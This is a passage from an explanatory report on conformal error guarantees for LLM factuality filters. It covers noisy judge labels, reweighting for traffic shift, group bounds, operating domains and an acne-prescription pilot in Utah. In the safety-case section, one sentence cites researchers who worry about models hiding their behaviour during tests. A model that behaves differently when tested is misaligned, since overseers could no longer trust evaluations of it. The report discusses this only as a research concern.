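Suppose a tenth of the labels are random, there are ten possible labels, and the prediction sets contain two on average. If the sets cover 85 percent of the noisy labels, they cover (0.85 − 0.02) / 0.9 = 92.2 percent of the true ones. A developer with a 90 percent target could therefore lower the threshold.

The correction fits an LLM judge poorly. Random labels usually make a classifier's threshold too strict, whereas errors that the judge misses make a factuality threshold too lenient. A more general version allows for different kinds of mistake, but according to *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), it still assumes that, given the true label, the noise doesn't depend on the input. A judge probably misses more errors about an obscure local official than about a film star, since it can find less evidence. Correcting with a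 single miss rate would then leave the threshold too lenient for users who ask about obscure people.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference needs no model of the judge's mistakes. It measures the error rate on many machine-labelled answers, then corrects it with the average difference between human and machine labels on a small random sample:

estimated error rate = machine rate on the large sample + (human rate − machine rate on the small sample)

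Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers and rejects 1,000 of them, or 10 percent. Experts then label a separate random sample of 500 answers from the same traffic:

| On the 500 answers | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects | 44 | 8.8% |
| Experts reject | 64 | 12.8% |
| Errors the judge missed | 20 | 4.0% |

The estimate is 10 + 4 = 14 percent. The experts' labels alone would have given 12.8 percent, but the judge rejected fewer answers in the small sample than in the large one, which suggests that the small sample happened to be slightly easy. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 for the experts' labels alone. Without the judge, the experts would have had to read and label roughly 1,400 private conversations instead of 500 to get the same precision.

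The gain depends on the judge's accuracy, and verdicts unrelated to the truth would add noise. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the machine labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. The paper also cites evidence that the basic method can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and its software requires at least 15. In the example above, 15 expert labels would leave a standard error of about 5 points, which is far too large to check a 10 percent limit.

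This method estimates the error rate at a threshold the developer has already chosen, but it doesn't extend the conformal guarantee to the true labels. A developer could set the threshold on machine labels and then use a fresh sample to test whether the true error rate is below the target. In the example it clearly isn't, so the developer would have to raise the threshold and test again, allowing for the greater chance of passing by luck when tests are repeated.

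The correction is also only as accurate as the human labels. If tired contractors miss errors that the judge detects, the correction will move the estimate away from the truth. A few hundred careful labels from experts with time to search are more useful here than several thousand hurried ones.

### Judges tested on the wrong questions

LLM judges do much better on curated questions with short answers. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), an automatic grader deciding whether a model had initially answered correctly reached an F1 score of 0.989 against human-reviewed labels, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2 percent of 4,160 responses to short factual questions, although both could be wrong when they agree. These graders mostly have to decide whether two short answers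 mean the same thing. To grade a ChatGPT answer about tax, a judge has to identify the claims, find evidence and decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

A developer who validates a judge on a benchmark therefore makes the same mistake as one who calibrates on it. Suppose the judge misses 5 percent of errors on the benchmark but 30 percent on user traffic. If it measures an error rate of 10 percent on user traffic, the developer would estimate a true rate of 10.5 percent, when it is actually 14.3 percent. Chen and colleagues checked gpt-5-nano by hand only on biographies, but also used it to label mathematics and search questions, where its accuracy could be quite different.

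The human-labelled sample has to come from the traffic the guarantee covers, including its languages and long conversations. The developer also has to use the same version of the judge on the sample as on the rest of that traffic, with the same instructions and search tools. If the provider updates the judge, the developer can run the new version on the sample and compare its verdicts with the existing human labels, provided the conversations are still stored.

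## Correcting a calibration set that does not match traffic

A developer with 1,000 labelled answers to curated questions, or to last winter's traffic, may want to adjust them to fit current prompts instead of paying for new labels. One approach gives more weight to the calibration questions that resemble current traffic. Another sets a separate error bound for each group of questions, so that it no longer matters how common each group is.

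### Weighting each score by the density ratio

Tibshirani and colleagues proved that a conformal guarantee survives covariate shift, a change only in which questions arrive, if each calibration score counts in proportion to the density ratio. Let w(x) be that ratio for question x: how much more common it is in traffic than in the calibration set. When a new question x arrives, calibration score i receives the share

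pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new question's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite and gives it the remaining share, which is w(x) divided by the same sum. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rank rule.

Density ratio weights are applied in the same way as the design weights that undo oversampling of a topic. But developers usually have to estimate the density ratio, whereas they know the design weights because they chose the sampling rates.

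Suppose a calibration set has 15 general questions and 5 about law, while traffic is half general and half law. General questions are 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3 as common in traffic as in the calibration set, and law questions are 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 times as common. Only the ratio of the weights matters in the formula, so they can be 1 for general questions and 3 for law questions. Each score is the answer's lowest safe threshold, as in factuality filtering. The target error rate is 20 percent to keep the example small.

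| Rank | Kind of question | Score | Running total of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | General | 0.40 or less | 7 |
| 8 | Law | 0.45 | 10 |
| 9–13 | General | 0.48 to 0.58 | 15 |
| 14 | Law | 0.62 | 18 |
| 15–16 | General | 0.66 and 0.70 | 20 |
| 17 | Law | 0.74 | 23 |
| 18 | General | 0.79 | 24 |
| 19 | Law | 0.86 | 27 |
| 20 | Law | 0.93 | 30 |

The ordinary rule takes the score at rank ⌈21 × 0.8⌉ = 17, which is 0.74. One of the 15 general questions (6.7 percent) and two of the five law questions (40 percent) have higher scores, so their answers would keep a false claim. On evenly split traffic, the error rate would be 0.5 × 6.7 + 0.5 × 40 = 23.3 percent, above the target.

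With weights, a new law question brings the total weight to 33, so the running total must reach 0.8 × 33 = 26.4, which it first does at a score of 0.86. A new general question brings the total weight to 31, so the running total must reach 24.8, which also gives 0.86. Only one law question scores above that threshold, so the estimated error rate on traffic falls to 10 percent. The drop is large because each of the five law questions represents a tenth of traffic.

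The proof changes one step of the ordinary argument. Suppose you see all 21 cases but don't know which one is new. If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's probability of being new is proportional to its density ratio, so any particular law question is three times as likely to be new as any particular general question. The shares in the formula are these probabilities.

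### Questions that no weight can represent

The guarantee requires that a given answer to a given question is as likely to be correct in use as it was during calibration. An election can break this condition, because an answer naming the old prime minister becomes wrong after being labelled correct, even if people ask the question as often as before.

The density ratio also has to be finite, so every kind of question in traffic must have had some chance of entering the calibration set. If the calibration set has no questions in Yoruba, there are no Yoruba scores to weight, and giving English scores more weight does not help estimate how often the model is wrong in Yoruba. If Yoruba questions make up 5 percent of traffic and the weights hold the error rate at exactly 10 percent on everything else, the overall error rate could be as high as 0.95 × 10 + 5 = 14.5 percent, because the model could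 be wrong on every Yoruba question.

Questions that are scarce in the calibration set, rather than absent, cause a different problem. Suppose the set in the example had contained 19 general questions and one about law. Each law question would need 19 times the weight of a general one, so a new law question would hold 19/57, or a third, of the total weight. Its score counts as infinite, so the finite scores could add up to only two thirds of the weight, short of the required 80 percent. The threshold would then be infinite. The guarantee would still hold, but a factuality filter would delete every claim and leave the user with an empty answer.

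*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) addresses both problems. It weights the calibration cases to resemble the new cases as closely as possible on average, with a cap on each weight. A selective version leaves out new cases that the calibration cases can't represent, while keeping at least a minimum share set by the user. Its coverage result applies only to the cases it keeps, and a chatbot could abstain on the rest.

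In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the method cut the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing approaches. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Even with the equivalent of 1,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the bound's allowance for chance is about 19 percentage points at 90 percent confidence, which is too large for the bound alone to support a 10 percent error limit.

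### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled prompts

A developer can estimate the density ratio using unlabeled prompts from traffic. One common method pools the calibration questions with an equal number of traffic prompts and trains a classifier to predict the source of each. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80 percent chance of coming from traffic, the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the estimated density ratio is 4. In the earlier invented chatbot example, law questions made up 10 percent of the calibration set and 40 percent of traffic. In an equal pool, 80 percent of the law questions would come from traffic, which gives the correct ratio of 4.

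Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on measurements of wing sections, where a changed mix had reduced coverage from 90.2 to 82.2 percent. Weights based on the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8 percent, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0 percent. The weights also made coverage vary more between repetitions, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

This was an easy case because each wing section had only five measurements, and the researchers had built the shift in a form that one of their two classifiers could match exactly. The other classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that a case came from the test data, which gave an infinite weight. The researchers avoided this by keeping its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no weight could exceed 99. Such a cap keeps the weights finite, but it can also hide the fact that the calibration set has nothing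 comparable to the new case. When an estimate replaces the true ratio, the guarantee also depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Prompts are much harder to compare than wing sections. Benchmark prompts are so easy to tell from chat messages that if weights were based on the full text, many would be close to zero or infinite. Describing prompts more coarsely, for example by topic, makes the two sources overlap. But topic weights work only if the model is correct equally often in both sources within each topic, so they can't correct for a shift within health from questions about vitamins to questions about drug doses. The description has to capture whatever makes a question hard for the model, without being so detailed that the two sources no longer overlap.

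Sometimes privacy rules prevent anyone from reading the conversations, and a developer knows only what share of traffic each topic makes up. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case with two hospitals. Hospital B wants predictions based on hospital A's labelled patients, but it withholds one sensitive characteristic of each of its own patients and reveals only how common that characteristic is. This is enough to calculate the weights if patients with the characteristic are alike in both hospitals, and so are patients without it. A developer could use topic shares in the same way if questions within each topic were alike in the calibration set and in traffic.

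### Weights based on the meaning of a prompt

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* introduces DS-CP, which compares prompts by meaning. A small language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A classifier trained on the embeddings then supplies the weights.

DS-CP also avoids most of the infinite thresholds. It gives each new question the largest weight of any calibration question, rather than the new question's own weight, so one threshold serves a batch of prompts. If the calibration weights are equivalent to n equally weighted cases, the infinite score's share of the total weight lies between 1 / (n + 1) and 1 / (√n + 1). With a 10 percent target, the threshold can therefore become infinite only if n is below 81.

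This makes the method more usable but weakens the guarantee. A prompt unlike anything in the calibration set might have received an infinite threshold under the original rule, but now receives the same threshold as every other prompt in the batch. The DS-CP theorem allows coverage to fall below the target by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the calibration set and in traffic. Measuring that difference would require labelled answers from traffic.

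The researchers tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open-weight models. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90 percent coverage target, every model had pairs with coverage well below the target. For several models, more than half of the pairs fell short. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model and made serious shortfalls much less common, though it didn't eliminate them.

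DS-CP improved coverage most where ordinary coverage was lowest and changed it little where it was already adequate. Answer sets grew modestly overall. The researchers take the uneven gains as evidence that the method responds to the mismatch and doesn't simply enlarge every answer set. But some of the gain may come from a more cautious threshold. When two subjects are easy to tell apart, a few calibration questions receive most of the weight and the infinite score gets a larger share, which raises the threshold. This protects coverage even if the heavily weighted questions have little in common with the new ones.

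DS-CP needs a batch of traffic prompts before it can set a threshold. The experiments also cover only questions with six possible answers, so they don't measure how many claims a factuality filter would delete with these weights.

### Following a changing stream with CoFact

A batch of prompts goes out of date as people's interests change. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the density ratio after every prompt and uses it for factuality filtering. It needs labels for the initial calibration set but not for later answers.

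CoFact describes each prompt and its answer with a list of features and assumes that the density ratio is an exponential function of a weighted sum of those features. It runs several estimators of the ratio at once, with one restarting after every prompt and the others after every two, four, eight prompts and so on. Estimators that restart often can react to sudden changes, while those that run longer are steadier. CoFact averages their estimates, giving more weight to the estimators that have performed better, and uses the resulting ratio in the weighted rule to set the threshold for the current prompt.

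Their theorem concerns the average error rate over T prompts, with n labelled calibration answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between this average and the target is at most

max{(V / T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2)

V adds up how far the traffic distribution moves from each prompt to the next. The gap shrinks as n and T grow, but only if V grows more slowly than T. If traffic keeps changing by the same amount per prompt, V / T stays constant and the bound stops improving.

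The proof in the paper's appendix supports only a weaker result, with an exponent of 1/3 instead of 2/3. If V / T is 0.001, the weaker exponent makes the first term 0.1 instead of 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the true density ratio has the exponential form and never exceeds a fixed limit, so CoFact can't correct for a kind of prompt that the calibration set lacks.

An error rate can meet its target on average over time but be much higher over a shorter period. For example, if 200 of 2,000 answers contain a false claim, the average meets a 10 percent target. But if 150 of those 200 are among the first 500 answers, the error rate for early users is 30 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold over shorter periods.

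### Tests on simulated shifts

Hu and colleagues simulated shifts with the MedLFQA medical questions and with WikiData, the set of Wikipedia biographies described earlier. They calibrated on half of each set and drew 2,000 test questions from the other half, changing the mix over time to favour medical questions with longer answers and people whose Wikipedia pages have few readers. The mix changed gradually in one version and moved back and forth in three others, with similar results in all four.

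The table shows results for the gradual version, averaged over five runs, with a target of 90 percent. "Factual" is the share of filtered answers with no false claim.

| Method | MedLFQA: factual | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: factual | WikiData: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary threshold | 81.1% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Weights estimated once, from the first 500 prompts | 81.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
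| Weights estimated once, from all 2,000 prompts | 84.9% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Group-conditional method | 94.0% | 38.9% | 72.4% | 91.0% |
| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

On the medical questions, CoFact cut the share of answers with a false claim from 18.9 to 10.5 percent by deleting 28.5 percent of claims, more than three times as many as the ordinary filter deleted. On the biographies, the ordinary filter was already close to the target. Filtering with weights estimated once from all the prompts did as well as CoFact there and deleted slightly fewer claims, but a live system couldn't use those weights because it doesn't have future prompts.

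Another test raises doubts about why CoFact did better on the medical questions. Hu and colleagues used a test mix that differed from the calibration mix but stayed constant. CoFact reached 90.4 percent factuality and kept 71.3 percent of claims, while weights estimated once from all the prompts reached 85.9 percent and kept 86.2 percent. Because the test mix did not change, tracking changes over time cannot explain CoFact's higher factuality. CoFact may estimate the ratio better, or its weights may be uneven enough to make the threshold more cautious.

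CoFact also worked with a small calibration set of about 240 labelled medical answers. Factuality averaged 92.0 percent under the gradual shift, but the share of claims it kept fell to 61.3 percent.

Labels on live answers would allow a simpler method, adaptive conformal inference. It makes the filter stricter after an answer with an error and slightly more lenient after a correct one, without estimating any density ratio. Hu and colleagues tested it with the true label supplied after every answer, which a chatbot almost never has. Even then, the results depended heavily on the size of each adjustment. With adjustments of 0.0005, the method reached 88.2 percent factuality on the medical questions and kept 74.7 percent of claims. With adjustments of 0.005, the size its inventors recommended, it reached 97.5 percent factuality but kept only 20.7 percent of claims.

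### WildChat+ and real changes in topic

To test on real prompts, Hu and colleagues built WildChat+ from the public chat log WildChat. GPT-4o-mini selected prompts answerable from Wikipedia, and the researchers drew 1,450 at random. GPT-4o named the relevant articles, and an automated procedure labelled each claim against them. The mix of topics in the set changed over time. The researchers calibrated on the earlier half of the prompts and tested on the later half.

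The ordinary filter stayed below the 90 percent target for most of the test. CoFact was also below the target during the first 50 steps, when it had seen few of the new prompts, but came close to it after about step 150. A busy public chatbot would receive 150 prompts in moments, but a company's internal assistant that gets 20 questions a day would need more than a week. Its users would have less protection than promised during that time.

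WildChat+ is closer to user traffic than a set of biographies, but it includes only prompts that Wikipedia can answer. This leaves out most of what makes traffic difficult, such as questions about this morning's news, a user's employment contract or a pasted essay. Reweighting WildChat+ cannot restore these prompts, so a live system would have to filter its traffic the same way before using the threshold.

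Weighting also does not change the labels. In one of the paper's examples, CoFact deletes the claim that Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, is "open-source". The claim is labelled false. Most of the editor's code is open source, but Microsoft distributes the finished product under its own licence, so two careful labellers could disagree.

### A bound for every group

A developer who sets the error bound separately for each group of questions doesn't need the density ratio. Suppose the groups don't overlap and together cover all traffic. Let q₁ to q_K be their shares of traffic and e₁ to e_K their error rates. If every group's error rate is at most α, the overall rate is

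q₁e₁ + … + q_K e_K ≤ (q₁ + … + q_K) α = α

The shares of traffic always add up to 1, so the bound holds for any mix. If separate thresholds limit general knowledge, health and law to 10 percent each, the overall limit holds whether law makes up a tenth of traffic or nine-tenths.

The simplest way to get such a bound is to apply the rank rule separately in each group. Cherian and colleagues developed a more flexible method that also handles overlapping groups. Their threshold varies with chosen features of the prompt and answer, such as topic or length. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates the level that a chosen share of cases, here 90 percent, stay below. As in the ordinary rule, the fit includes the new case with a hypothetical score. If the data are exchangeable and the features include a yes-or-no indicator for each group, the error rate meets the target in every listed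 group.

The same result holds for any change in traffic whose density ratio is a weighted sum of the chosen features. For example, if prompt length is one of those features, the guarantee still holds under a shift in which a prompt's density ratio is proportional to its length.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies in five groups, from people whose Wikipedia pages had at least a million views in a month to those with fewer than 100. They counted an answer as a success if it kept at most three false claims. Unlike a single threshold, their method brought every group close to the target by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

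Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied overlapping groups, such as when a biography's subject belongs to several demographic groups. They found that an ordinary guarantee could hold over a whole set of biographies but fail within groups. One method they tested starts with a single threshold and finds the group whose error rate is furthest from the target, taking group size into account. It recalculates the threshold for that group's members and repeats the search until results on the calibration set stop improving. In their experiments, using group information improved results within groups and kept the guarantee over the whole set.

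### Where group guarantees fail

The short proof assumes that each group's error rate stays the same when traffic changes, so the bound can still fail if the questions within a group become harder.

The system also has to assign each new question to a group, and mistakes can change the mix inside a group. Suppose the invented chatbot's classifier files a tenth of law questions under health. On the calibration mix of 20 percent health and 10 percent law, misfiled law questions make up 1/21 of the health group, or 4.8 percent. On the traffic mix of 30 percent health and 40 percent law, they make up 4/34, or 11.8 percent, so the health threshold was set for a group with a smaller share of these harder questions.

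Overlapping groups leave another gap. Suppose a quarter of the calibration questions fall into each combination of topic and language:

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0% errors | 20% errors |
| Other topics | 20% errors | 0% errors |

The error rate is exactly 10 percent for health, other topics, English and other languages, so a guarantee for those four groups holds. But if a hospital abroad adopts the chatbot and most traffic becomes health questions in other languages, the overall rate approaches 20 percent. To prevent this, the developer would have to list each combination as a separate group, which multiplies the number of groups.

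Every group needs enough labelled answers. In Cherian and colleagues' test, the least-viewed people made up 1.5 percent of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration cases. The coverage of a separate threshold set on those 88 cases would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Twenty groups with 500 labelled answers each would require 10,000 labels. A group missing from the calibration set has no bound and no examples to reweight.

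In the CoFact tests, Cherian and colleagues' method reached only 72.4 percent factuality on the shifted biographies. Hu and colleagues conclude that group guarantees alone are not enough when traffic changes. The simulated shift favoured obscure people by an exponential formula. A weighted sum of groups or page-view counts can only approximate that formula, so the shift goes beyond what the guarantee covers.

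The shift may not explain the whole shortfall. The method kept 91 percent of claims on the biographies, while the ordinary filter kept 78 percent, so it was more lenient from the start. The definition of success may also have contributed, because Hu and colleagues reused Cherian and colleagues' code but counted any false claim as a failure, whereas the original biography experiment tolerated three. The CoFact paper doesn't include a run on biographies without any shift, which would show whether the method missed its target before the mix changed. The 72.4 percent figure is therefore a good reason to test a group method on later traffic before relying on it, but weak evidence of how much harm a changing mix does.

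### When nobody can identify the group

A developer may have labelled groups in the calibration set but be unable to recognise them in traffic, for example because paid testers stated their profession and ordinary users don't. The developer can then calculate a threshold for each group and apply the highest one to everyone. If the thresholds are 0.60 for general knowledge, 0.78 for health and 0.90 for law, using 0.90 keeps all three groups within the limit, because raising a threshold never adds a false claim. The limit holds for any mix of the three groups, even if the mix changes every hour.

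People asking easy questions lose claims under the shared threshold. For example, it deletes a general-knowledge claim with a score of 0.75, which would have passed its own group's threshold. The loss can be severe, as it was when Doula and Mühlhäuser used the strictest of their twelve thresholds.

### What each correction needs and costs

The methods differ in how much they need to know about traffic and in what their bounds cover:

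| Method | What it needs from traffic | What the bound covers | Cost in deleted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from a known density ratio | The exact ratio for each question | Average over the new traffic | Can be total when the new question has a very large weight |
| Weights estimated from a batch | Unlabelled prompts collected in advance | The same average, if the estimate is accurate | Moderate in the CoFact tests |
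| CoFact | Every prompt and answer as it arrives | Approximate average over a long period | 28.5% of claims on shifted MedLFQA, 25.2% on WikiData |
| Separate bound for each group | The group of each new question | Any mix of the listed groups | Highest for groups on which the model does badly |
| Highest group threshold | Only that all traffic belongs to the listed groups | Any mix of the listed groups | High for everyone |

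The percentages are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but they don't predict how many claims another developer would lose. At a 90 percent level, Cherian and colleagues kept an average of only 24 percent of claims in their own tests on MedLFQA with a standard confidence score, and 39 percent with a score trained to retain more. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the same questions, the ordinary filter kept 91 percent. The simulated shift is unlikely to account for such a large difference, so the two set-ups probably differ in other ways.

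A better confidence score reduces the drawbacks of every method in the table because it separates true claims from false ones better. Another option is to guarantee a lower probability of an error-free answer on hard questions. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, Cherian and colleagues' filter had to delete almost the whole answer to reach a 90 percent probability, but could keep nearly all of it at 63 percent. Their method chooses a probability for each question, aiming to keep at least 70 percent of the claims, and shows it to the user with the answer. On the medical questions, these probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent and matched how often the answers were free of errors. Someone asking about a vaccine might still prefer a shorter answer to one with a 37 percent chance of containing an error.

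Labelling a fresh sample from traffic may take less work than any of these corrections. Even with perfect weights, a threshold set from 1,000 answers in the invented chatbot's calibration mix is about as precise for its traffic as one set from 459 answers drawn at random from that traffic. A developer who can label 500 fresh answers would get similar precision without estimating a density ratio or listing groups. Reweighting is more useful when labellers aren't allowed to read live conversations, or when traffic changes faster than they can label it.

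## Whether an operating domain can be stated, and how to word the claim

A threshold set on fresh labels carries a guarantee only for the traffic the labels came from, so a developer still has to say which traffic that is. Engineers who build self-driving vehicles similarly write down an operating domain (the industry's term is "operational design domain"), which is the conditions of use within which a safety claim should hold. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give road layout, speed limits and weather as examples in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*.

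### What the domain does in a safety case

Engineers use the operating domain in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at Windscale, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The railway, offshore oil and other industries adopted them after accidents of their own.

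Engineers use the domain to work out which conditions to test, which hazards to look for, and when a vehicle has to slow down, stop or hand control to a person. A car designed for motorways in dry weather, for example, needs tests on dry motorways and some way of detecting rain.

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, explain why stating an operating domain works for ordinary machines. Engineers can choose parts that work within a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the surroundings in much the same way as the designers and can step in when conditions change. They argue that systems built on machine learning lack both advantages. A chatbot, for example, has no simple sensor to detect when a question is no longer about tax.

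A list of permitted conditions does not determine an error rate. A car that fails more often in rain will have a higher failure rate in a wet city than in a dry one, even if both cities are within the operating domain. A developer who promises a single error rate therefore has to state how common each condition is, or give a separate guarantee for each.

### Whether a model can have a domain, or only an application

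Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, called evaluating general-purpose models "intractable" without a defined domain, because the models have too many possible uses and so too many possible risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

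Khlaaf proposes describing a domain with categories that cover the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age, and the organisation's assets. The list of fields has 17 entries, including law and human health. A developer could use this list to search for hazards, but would need much finer entries to state an error rate. "Human health" includes both vitamins and drug doses, and the scheme doesn't record how often people ask about each.

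McDermid and colleagues also think that risk depends on the application. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses, because it works close to frail people. For the same robot in a factory, the main precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch it off.

The car industry has a procedure for analysing a component apart from any particular vehicle, but a case that one of the three researchers advised on shows how difficult this is. An electric motor could drive each wheel separately, or the rear axle and each front wheel, or only the rear wheels. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

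The application also determines what counts as an error. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. A large jump in dose counts as an error here because sudden changes can harm these patients. The recommended dose jumped by more than a set amount in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers retrained the system to avoid such jumps, the figure fell to 8 percent.

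Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want more than a named application. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they criticise safety cases for the most capable AI models because most begin only at deployment, with the claim that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing seriously wrong. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because test planes didn't crash. By this standard, a calibrated threshold is one test result in a much longer argument, which should continue until the system goes out of service.

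Naming the application may not be enough for existing methods either. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note in *What's Your Context* that language models already power conversational assistants in clinics and explain the decisions of self-driving cars. These models can be more complex than methods built for a specific context were designed to handle.

Habli and colleagues argue for assessing the model as well. They agree that safety depends on context, but think that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model doesn't do these things, and to assess the remaining risks once they know where it will be used. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has separate parts for the model and the system around it, and requires the system to stay sufficiently safe outside its operating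 context. Developers of a tax chatbot would therefore need evidence about what it does with medical questions, even if they claim accuracy only for tax.

Those who say that only an application can have an operating domain seem to be right about error rates. A model's error rate can change greatly with the questions or the serving settings. A single figure for "the model" would have to be measured on one set of questions under one group of settings, so it would describe a use of the model.

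This position is hard to put into practice because a hundred applications need a hundred labelled samples, and a public chatbot is itself an application whose users may ask about anything. Its developer can't list the intended uses the way Khlaaf recommends without turning many people away, but can describe the questions people actually send.

A description can also be wrong about where the system works. Ryan and McDermid show a picture of street art that an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. To a person, a painted wall is an ordinary part of a city street, so it falls inside the domain. They propose probing a model to find out where it works, then building detectors for those limits, though they aren't sure how feasible this is. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may not be hard for a model. Similarly, an accountant may see "income tax" as one topic, but a chatbot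 could be reliable on rules that thousands of websites repeat and unreliable on last month's changes.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

A useful definition of an operating domain lets someone decide whether a question is inside the domain and lets the system detect questions that fall outside it. To support an error rate, the definition must also specify how common each kind of question is and how long the description stays accurate.

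| Definition | Can anyone tell if an input is inside? | Does the system notice leaving? | Are frequencies known? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed task | Mostly | Partly, through referrals and follow-up | Only after the first users | For an agreed term |
| A list of topics enforced by a classifier | Usually | Only when the classifier is right | No | Until users or the classifier change |
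| Traffic like that of a dated period | Not from a single question | Only by comparing many questions | Yes, for that period | Probably weeks |
| Closeness to the calibration set | Yes, by a chosen measure | For odd questions, not for a changed mix | No | Until facts or settings change |

### A closed task: acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and use an app to scan their face from five angles. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that the system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

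Physicians check the system's work in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes from the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
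| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10 percent each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

This is close to the way vehicle engineers use a domain. Age, state of residence and type of drug are easy to check. Severity is harder, because the app calculates a severity score from the photographs. If it misclassified another skin condition as mild acne, it could count the patient as inside the domain. Weekly check-ins should catch some of these mistakes, since patients who don't improve move on to a clinician.

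The company's chief medical adviser told the local broadcaster KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those cases can't show who will sign up for a $4.99-a-month app, so the first direct evidence about the mix of patients comes from the first people to use it.

A hundred patients is a small sample. If physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of disagreement is 10.2 percent. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of such events is 0.6 percent, and a harm affecting one patient in 200 would have an 8 percent chance of not appearing in the sample. Agreement with physicians is also only a proxy for correctness.

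The boundary is legally binding because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company relief from licensing rules only for the activities in its proposal, and only for 12 months. All parties must sign any amendment to the proposal. The agreement also lets the company give individual records, without identifying details, to outside auditors whom the state has vetted. The medical adviser hopes to treat patients as young as 13 one day, but results from adults wouldn't show how often the system is wrong about this new population.

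In another Utah pilot, AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and a random safety review covers about 10 percent of later prescriptions, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting by class prevents good results on a common drug from hiding poor ones on a rare drug. With no errors in 250 renewals, the upper limit on the error rate for that class would be 1.2 percent.

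A developer can get this much clarity only by giving up most of what people use a chatbot for.

### A list of topics enforced by a classifier

A less drastic option is to publish a list of permitted topics and use a classifier to turn away questions about anything else. In an invented example, 40 percent of the questions sent to a chatbot are about tax, its only permitted topic. The classifier admits 95 percent of the tax questions and 5 percent of the others. The chatbot answers everything the classifier admits, and its error rate is 10 percent on tax and 50 percent on other topics.

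| | Share of all questions | Admitted, as a share of all questions | Share of answered questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 40% | 38% | 92.7% | 10% |
| Other topics | 60% | 3% | 7.3% | 50% |

The error rate over all answers is (38 × 10 + 3 × 50) / 41 = 12.9 percent. A developer who had calibrated on tax questions alone would have promised 10 percent. To lower the overall rate to 10 percent without improving the classifier, the developer would have to reduce the error rate on tax questions to about 6.8 percent.

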